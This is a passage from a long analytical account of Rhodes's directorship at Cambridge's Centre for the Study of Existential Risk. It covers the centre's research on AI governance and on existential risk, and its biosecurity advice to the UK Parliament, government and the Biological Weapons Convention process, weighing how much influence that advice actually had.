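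The AI strand included Ó hÉigeartaigh's joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. CSER lists no paper on AI among Rhodes's publications. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published a paper on how Europe and North America could cooperate with East Asia on AI. They argued that misunderstanding damages trust between these regions more than real disagreement does. They also argued that countries can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the values behind it, and that they don't need common standards for everything. Their proposed remedies included translating key documents and exchanging researchers. The weakness in their argument is that a government may understand a rival well and still want to get ahead of it.

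Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh's partner on a separate grant, led a study of AI safety research. He and his co-authors used a large collection of research and media documents to compare the kinds of AI people were building with the kinds safety researchers studied. They concluded that safety research focused too heavily on a few techniques and did too little to anticipate later systems. Shahar Avin addressed the same problem with *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about how AI might develop.

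### Weaknesses the centre saw in its own field

CSER held its Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016, 2018 and 2020. Rhodes introduced the 2018 conference, which CSER organised around four challenges for the field: evaluation and impact, evidence, scope and focus, and communication. Evaluation may be the hardest, because if a catastrophe does not happen, nobody can easily tell whether research helped to prevent it. Evidence is a related problem, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

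Some of the centre's later work took up these challenges. Mani's job was to test which ways of communicating global risk lead people to act. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers had used to quantify existential risks. They found no single best method, and that people in the field often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre deserves credit for publishing this criticism, which applied to its own community.

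Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, published a reply to their review. In a friendly response, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk included in its report for May to September 2020, they broadly agreed with him on the topics he covered but thought three points needed more work: the value judgements hidden in a term like "existential catastrophe", whether researchers could easily improve their choice of methods, and how far a probability depends on its context. Baum was outside the Centre but had written a report with Rhodes. His reply concerned a single paper, so it does not assess the whole programme. The scans and the 80 questions went through peer review at *eLife* and *PLOS ONE*, which checked how the researchers did the work but not whether it made anyone safer.

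The 2020 conference revisited Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century* to consider how the field had developed since. CSER planned it as an invitation-only event to allow detailed discussion, which is reasonable for a working meeting but would have done little to communicate with anyone outside.

### The field since Rhodes's directorship

Lalitha Sundaram and Mani, both still at CSER, reviewed the field for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The review divides the field's history into three waves, as Beard and Émile Torres had proposed. The first wave consisted of scientists alarmed by their own discoveries, such as the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, and the second of philosophers led by Nick Bostrom. In the third, researchers from many disciplines study how failures spread through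 connected systems, often using horizon scans and other ways of collecting expert judgement. Rhodes's argument about combinations belongs to the third wave, as does most of the biological work done during her leadership.

The number of publications has risen steeply since about 2010, but the total depends heavily on how one counts. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents up to 2024 when they searched the Scopus database for "existential risk", and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Some of these will be irrelevant, because people also write about "existential risks" to an industry. Other work is missing, because much of the field's output appears in reports, online forums and shared documents. TERRA's volunteers had screened far more abstracts in ten months, because they were looking for relevant research regardless of the terms it used.

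*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on the field itself is still scarce. Sundaram and Kemp also co-wrote the paper, so present and former CSER staff are doing a good part of this research.

The order of priorities has changed little since Ó hÉigeartaigh described it to Sergay. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), he rates the extinction risk from volcanoes, asteroids and space weather as low. He is less certain about human-made dangers, including climate change, biological agents, nuclear war and AI, and thinks these are the most worthwhile to prevent.

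The field remains geographically narrow. Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the publications that Sundaram and Mani counted, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. They found no institution in Asia or Africa devoted explicitly to existential or global catastrophic risk. The second bioengineering scan had a similar but smaller problem in 2019, when none of its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia could attend the workshop in Cambridge.

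## Advising the UK government, Parliament and the United Nations

CSER's researchers hold no formal position in government, so they depend on politicians and officials who want outside advice. Rhodes advised both while at the centre. Parliament published some of her written and spoken advice, so it can be compared with what ministers later did.

### Routes into government

Written evidence is the most open route, because anyone may send in a submission when a parliamentary committee begins an inquiry and announces its topics. The committee numbers each submission, usually publishes it, and may cite it in a report. It also invites a few witnesses to answer questions in person. Ministers normally reply to the report but do not have to accept any of it.

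Other routes to government are harder to trace. The Centre for Science and Policy runs a fellowship programme through which senior civil servants meet Cambridge researchers, including CSER's. In May 2019 Rhodes joined a roundtable on technologies that need global coordination, run with the Cabinet Office's G7 and G20 team. In June she took part in a workshop on national security with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and in September she described CSER's and BioRISC's work to a biosafety group at Public Health England. CSER reported all three events to its Management Board without mentioning any result. The invitations suggest that officials thought Rhodes worth hearing, but they are not evidence that any official acted differently afterwards.

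In 2019, CSER published a policy report that gave governments 59 options for understanding global catastrophic risks better, such as improving risk management and building up research. CSER staff discussed the report with policymakers in London, New York, Washington, San Francisco and Canberra.

Some of CSER's policy connections were personal. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, arranged to spend about a day a week at CSER. He, Rhodes, Sutherland and David Aldridge published a letter in *Nature* on the threat that Brexit posed to biosecurity. CSER also told its board, in a list of its policy engagement, that the board's chair, Dasgupta, would lead a government review of the economics of biodiversity. Dasgupta was an eminent economist, and the Treasury would probably have known of him without CSER.

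### The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations gave CSER a more regular audience in Parliament. Such groups bring together interested MPs and peers, but they can't summon ministers or demand a reply. In 2019 the group held events on swarming drones and technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Rhodes spoke at its event "Global Pandemics: Is the UK Prepared?", alongside Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute and David Heymann of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The event took place in November 2018, more than a year before the first Covid-19 outbreak. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates it to November 2019, but this must be an error, because the date appears in a spring 2019 report on the previous five months.

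Rhodes also took part in a closed briefing for the group on 21 January 2020, ten days before the first confirmed case in Britain. Closed briefings let politicians ask basic questions and experts answer frankly, but outsiders cannot check what the experts advised or whether anyone acted on it.

### Three submissions to one inquiry

In July 2019, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry into the government's first Biological Security Strategy, published a year earlier. The strategy was supposed to coordinate departments against natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats, according to the committee's *Biosecurity and human health*. Rhodes contributed to three of the submissions to the inquiry.

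Rhodes wrote one submission, BHH0007, alone as CSER's executive director. It covered the international governance of biosecurity and human health, including its "challenges and opportunities for coordination and coherence". She also led the drafting of BHH0005, which BioRISC submitted.

The last, BHH0010, came out of a workshop at Oxford on 23 August 2019, and Rhodes was one of its 15 authors. In four hours the participants collected 46 ideas, examined eight of them in detail and agreed on four. Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues (2019), in *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, recommended:

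- a liaison officer in the Home Office to connect biologists with the security services, modelled on a post at the FBI;
- a Home Office minister responsible for dual-use research and technology;
- a Biosecurity Leadership Council, where government, industry and academia could meet;
- a National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety, to change the culture of industry and academia.

Nelson and colleagues argued for the minister by pointing out that the 2018 strategy had promised a central point of contact for dual-use research, but a year later nobody held the job. They also noted that Britain still had no rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, although a *Guardian* journalist had ordered a short piece of smallpox sequence by post in 2006.

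### What the committee and the government did

The general election of December 2019 ended the inquiry before the committee had heard any witnesses. The successor committee started again in 2020, using Covid-19 as a test of the strategy. It took new written evidence and heard ten witnesses, but Rhodes neither contributed to the written evidence nor testified.

In *Biosecurity and national security* (2020), the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found a "striking absence" of leadership. The board meant to oversee the strategy had met twice, and the ministerial committee above it no longer existed. The government had held one large pandemic exercise in a decade, Exercise Cygnus in 2016, which did not cover the detection of cases. The committee recommended a national centre for biosecurity, a task force in the Cabinet Office, a published action plan and a yearly report to Parliament.

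The national centre is the closest match with BHH0010, but Nelson and colleagues wanted a centre that would change how scientists and companies behave, while the committee wanted one that would gather evidence for policy and contribute to the national risk assessment. The committee also placed leadership in the Cabinet Office rather than with a Home Office minister. Nelson and colleagues had asked for continuing scrutiny by Parliament, but the committee credited the idea of a yearly report to Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute.

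One of the committee's footnotes lists BHH0005 and BHH0010 among many submissions that had warned about dual-use research and the misuse of new technologies. Another cites them beside a news story about hackers who obtained documents on a Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency in December 2020. Rhodes and her co-authors wrote both submissions in 2019, before the vaccine existed, so the committee was presumably using them to support a general point about the security of biological data, which BHH0010 had illustrated with a 2018 cyber-attack on Genomics England. Counting citations like this one could overstate Rhodes's influence.

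BHH0007 is harder to connect with the outcome. The committee's section on international work is mostly about overseas aid, vaccines and the World Health Organization, and its footnotes do not cite Rhodes. The committee mentioned the weak verification of the Biological Weapons Convention elsewhere, but it took that point from Lewis.

In its refreshed 2023 strategy, the UK Government promised to "formalise central leadership, governance and accountabilities", which addresses the committee's main criticism, at least on paper. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that describes BHH0010 as its own submission, welcomed the government's new mechanism for consulting outside experts and noted that BHH0010 had proposed one. The mechanism does resemble the proposal, but the think tank has an interest in pointing this out. By then the government had been through a pandemic, which was a much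 stronger reason to change than a submission from 2019.

Rhodes's colleagues took part in the refresh after she had stepped down. Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) advised on the new strategy for CSER and BioRISC in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*. Sutherland and Ó hÉigeartaigh were co-authors, but Rhodes was not.

### Evidence to the House of Lords

The fullest public account of Rhodes's advice during her directorship is *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), a transcript from the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. She appeared on 3 February 2021 for BioRISC, alongside Cassidy Nelson, lead author of BHH0010, and the biosecurity lawyer Opi Outhwaite.

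When asked whether the 2018 strategy was still fit for purpose, Rhodes said it needed updating and focused on how the government had planned to implement it. The United States had published a similar strategy at about the same time and given roughly a third of it to implementation, while Britain's had one page on the subject, which described only the governance structure. Without a list of what each department must deliver and by when, Parliament has little basis for holding anyone to account. She wanted a central unit that people outside government could see and deal with.

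She also thought the strategy rested on unstated assumptions, including that serious outbreaks happen elsewhere and that diseases passing from animals to people are a matter for vets, which left public health bodies paying too little attention to these diseases. On Covid-19, she criticised the lack of border controls, the narrow exercises, the failure to fix known shortages of protective equipment, and years of underinvestment in spare hospital capacity. The public's cooperation had surprised her. She expected governments to lose interest soon, as they tend to after an outbreak, leaving little time to learn lessons.

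Nelson wanted a new institute responsible for preparing for every kind of biological threat. Rhodes was less eager to create one immediately, because she worried that bodies founded in the middle of a pandemic would stay focused on it. The government had just set up a Joint Biosecurity Centre, which she said seemed in effect to be a centre for Covid data, and was about to create a National Institute for Health Protection. She still wanted a body with a wider remit than synthetic biology, which is consistent with BHH0010.

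When a peer asked each witness for a single recommendation, Rhodes chose capacities that would help with many risks, especially local capacities such as health workers who can investigate an outbreak and already have the community's trust. This is sensible for a government that doesn't know what the next disaster will be, but it is difficult to turn into a commitment that Parliament could check. Rhodes criticised the strategy for the same problem.

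Two members of the committee already knew Rhodes's work, so the invitation is not quite independent recognition. Rees, who co-founded CSER, and Browne, who declared at the start that he worked closely with BioRISC, both questioned her. Nothing suggests that either connection was improper, and Rhodes was well qualified to appear.

CSER sent the same committee its own written evidence, which five of Rhodes's colleagues prepared. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues recommended analysing an extreme risk by identifying which vital system it damages, how the damage spreads across the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, for example, a disease attacks the body, spreads through transport networks and human contact, and becomes a catastrophe if governments identify it too late. They concluded, much as Rhodes did, that the government should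 strengthen systems that matter in several kinds of disaster, such as food and power.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Rhodes regards the Biological Weapons Convention as a strong norm supported by weak institutions. Hardly any government would admit to wanting biological weapons. But the treaty has no verification system, because talks on creating one failed in 2001, so a state that suspects another of cheating has no routine way to check. The members also review the relevant science only about every five years, which is slow for a field that changes as fast as biotechnology.

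She proposed more regular scientific review, with more scientists taking part. In slides published by British Pugwash (2020), a group of scientists and others concerned with weapons of mass destruction, she said scientists could press governments to strengthen the Convention, join its advisory and review processes, help other countries build capacity, and uphold the norm against misuse in their own profession. She had done some of this herself. According to her University of Cambridge profile, she contributed to work by national science academies on the security implications of genome editing and on the governance of dual-use research.

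Professional norms matter more when a treaty has no inspectors, because the people in a laboratory may be the only ones who know what happens there. Without inspectors, those norms are also easier to evade. In the Lords, Rees asked how well anyone could enforce rules on biology when one or two people might cause a catastrophe, perhaps in an unregistered private laboratory. Rhodes agreed that enforcement would be difficult and said this was why attention was turning to the culture and education of scientists.

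She then said that a course on misuse has to explain the risks without teaching a malicious student what to try. Controlling knowledge is difficult in other ways too. Export controls were designed for equipment and materials, but a researcher can now send biological data abroad without shipping anything. Scientists openly publish the genetic sequences of pathogens, which someone could misuse but which other scientists need to respond to a pandemic. Rhodes wanted the scientific and security communities to work out a compromise, but she did not say what it might be.

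Nelson was more hopeful and told the committee that controls can work without stopping everyone. If they make enough of the steps difficult, far fewer people will be able to complete them all. This is a good argument for restricting equipment or screening DNA orders, but it works less well for a sequence that is already online.

CSER researchers attended an annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's member states in Rhodes's last months as project manager, and have also presented a bioengineering horizon scan there. Such presentations can tell diplomats about technologies they had missed, but creating a verification system requires consensus among the members, so a single government can block it. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification and scientific review on its agenda. The next review conference is due by 2027.

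### Colleagues' advice on AI

Rhodes's colleagues wrote CSER's advice on AI to the UN and the EU, most of it shortly before she became executive director. Kemp, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zoe Cremer set out options for governing AI internationally in a submission to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired. According to CSER, the panel received more than 150 submissions and chose this as one of five to highlight at an online meeting. Being chosen is better evidence of influence than attending meetings, because people outside CSER compared the advice with other submissions, but it does not show that the panel adopted any of it. CSER claimed only that the advice "may influence" policymakers.

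The centre made bolder claims about its influence on the EU. Belfield and Avin had commented on the draft ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI, drawing attention to recommendations in an earlier report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In spring 2019 the centre told its board that this had "helped influence" the guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe". In its next report it claimed only that the guidelines "reflected" the advice and were "likely to affect" behaviour.

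The milder wording is easier to defend, since a text can reflect advice that its authors never read. To show influence, CSER would need to identify a passage in the final guidelines that was not in the draft and that follows Belfield and Avin's comments more closely than anyone else's. Neither report to the board identifies such a passage. The expert group could also have taken the same recommendations directly from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which case that report's authors would deserve the credit.
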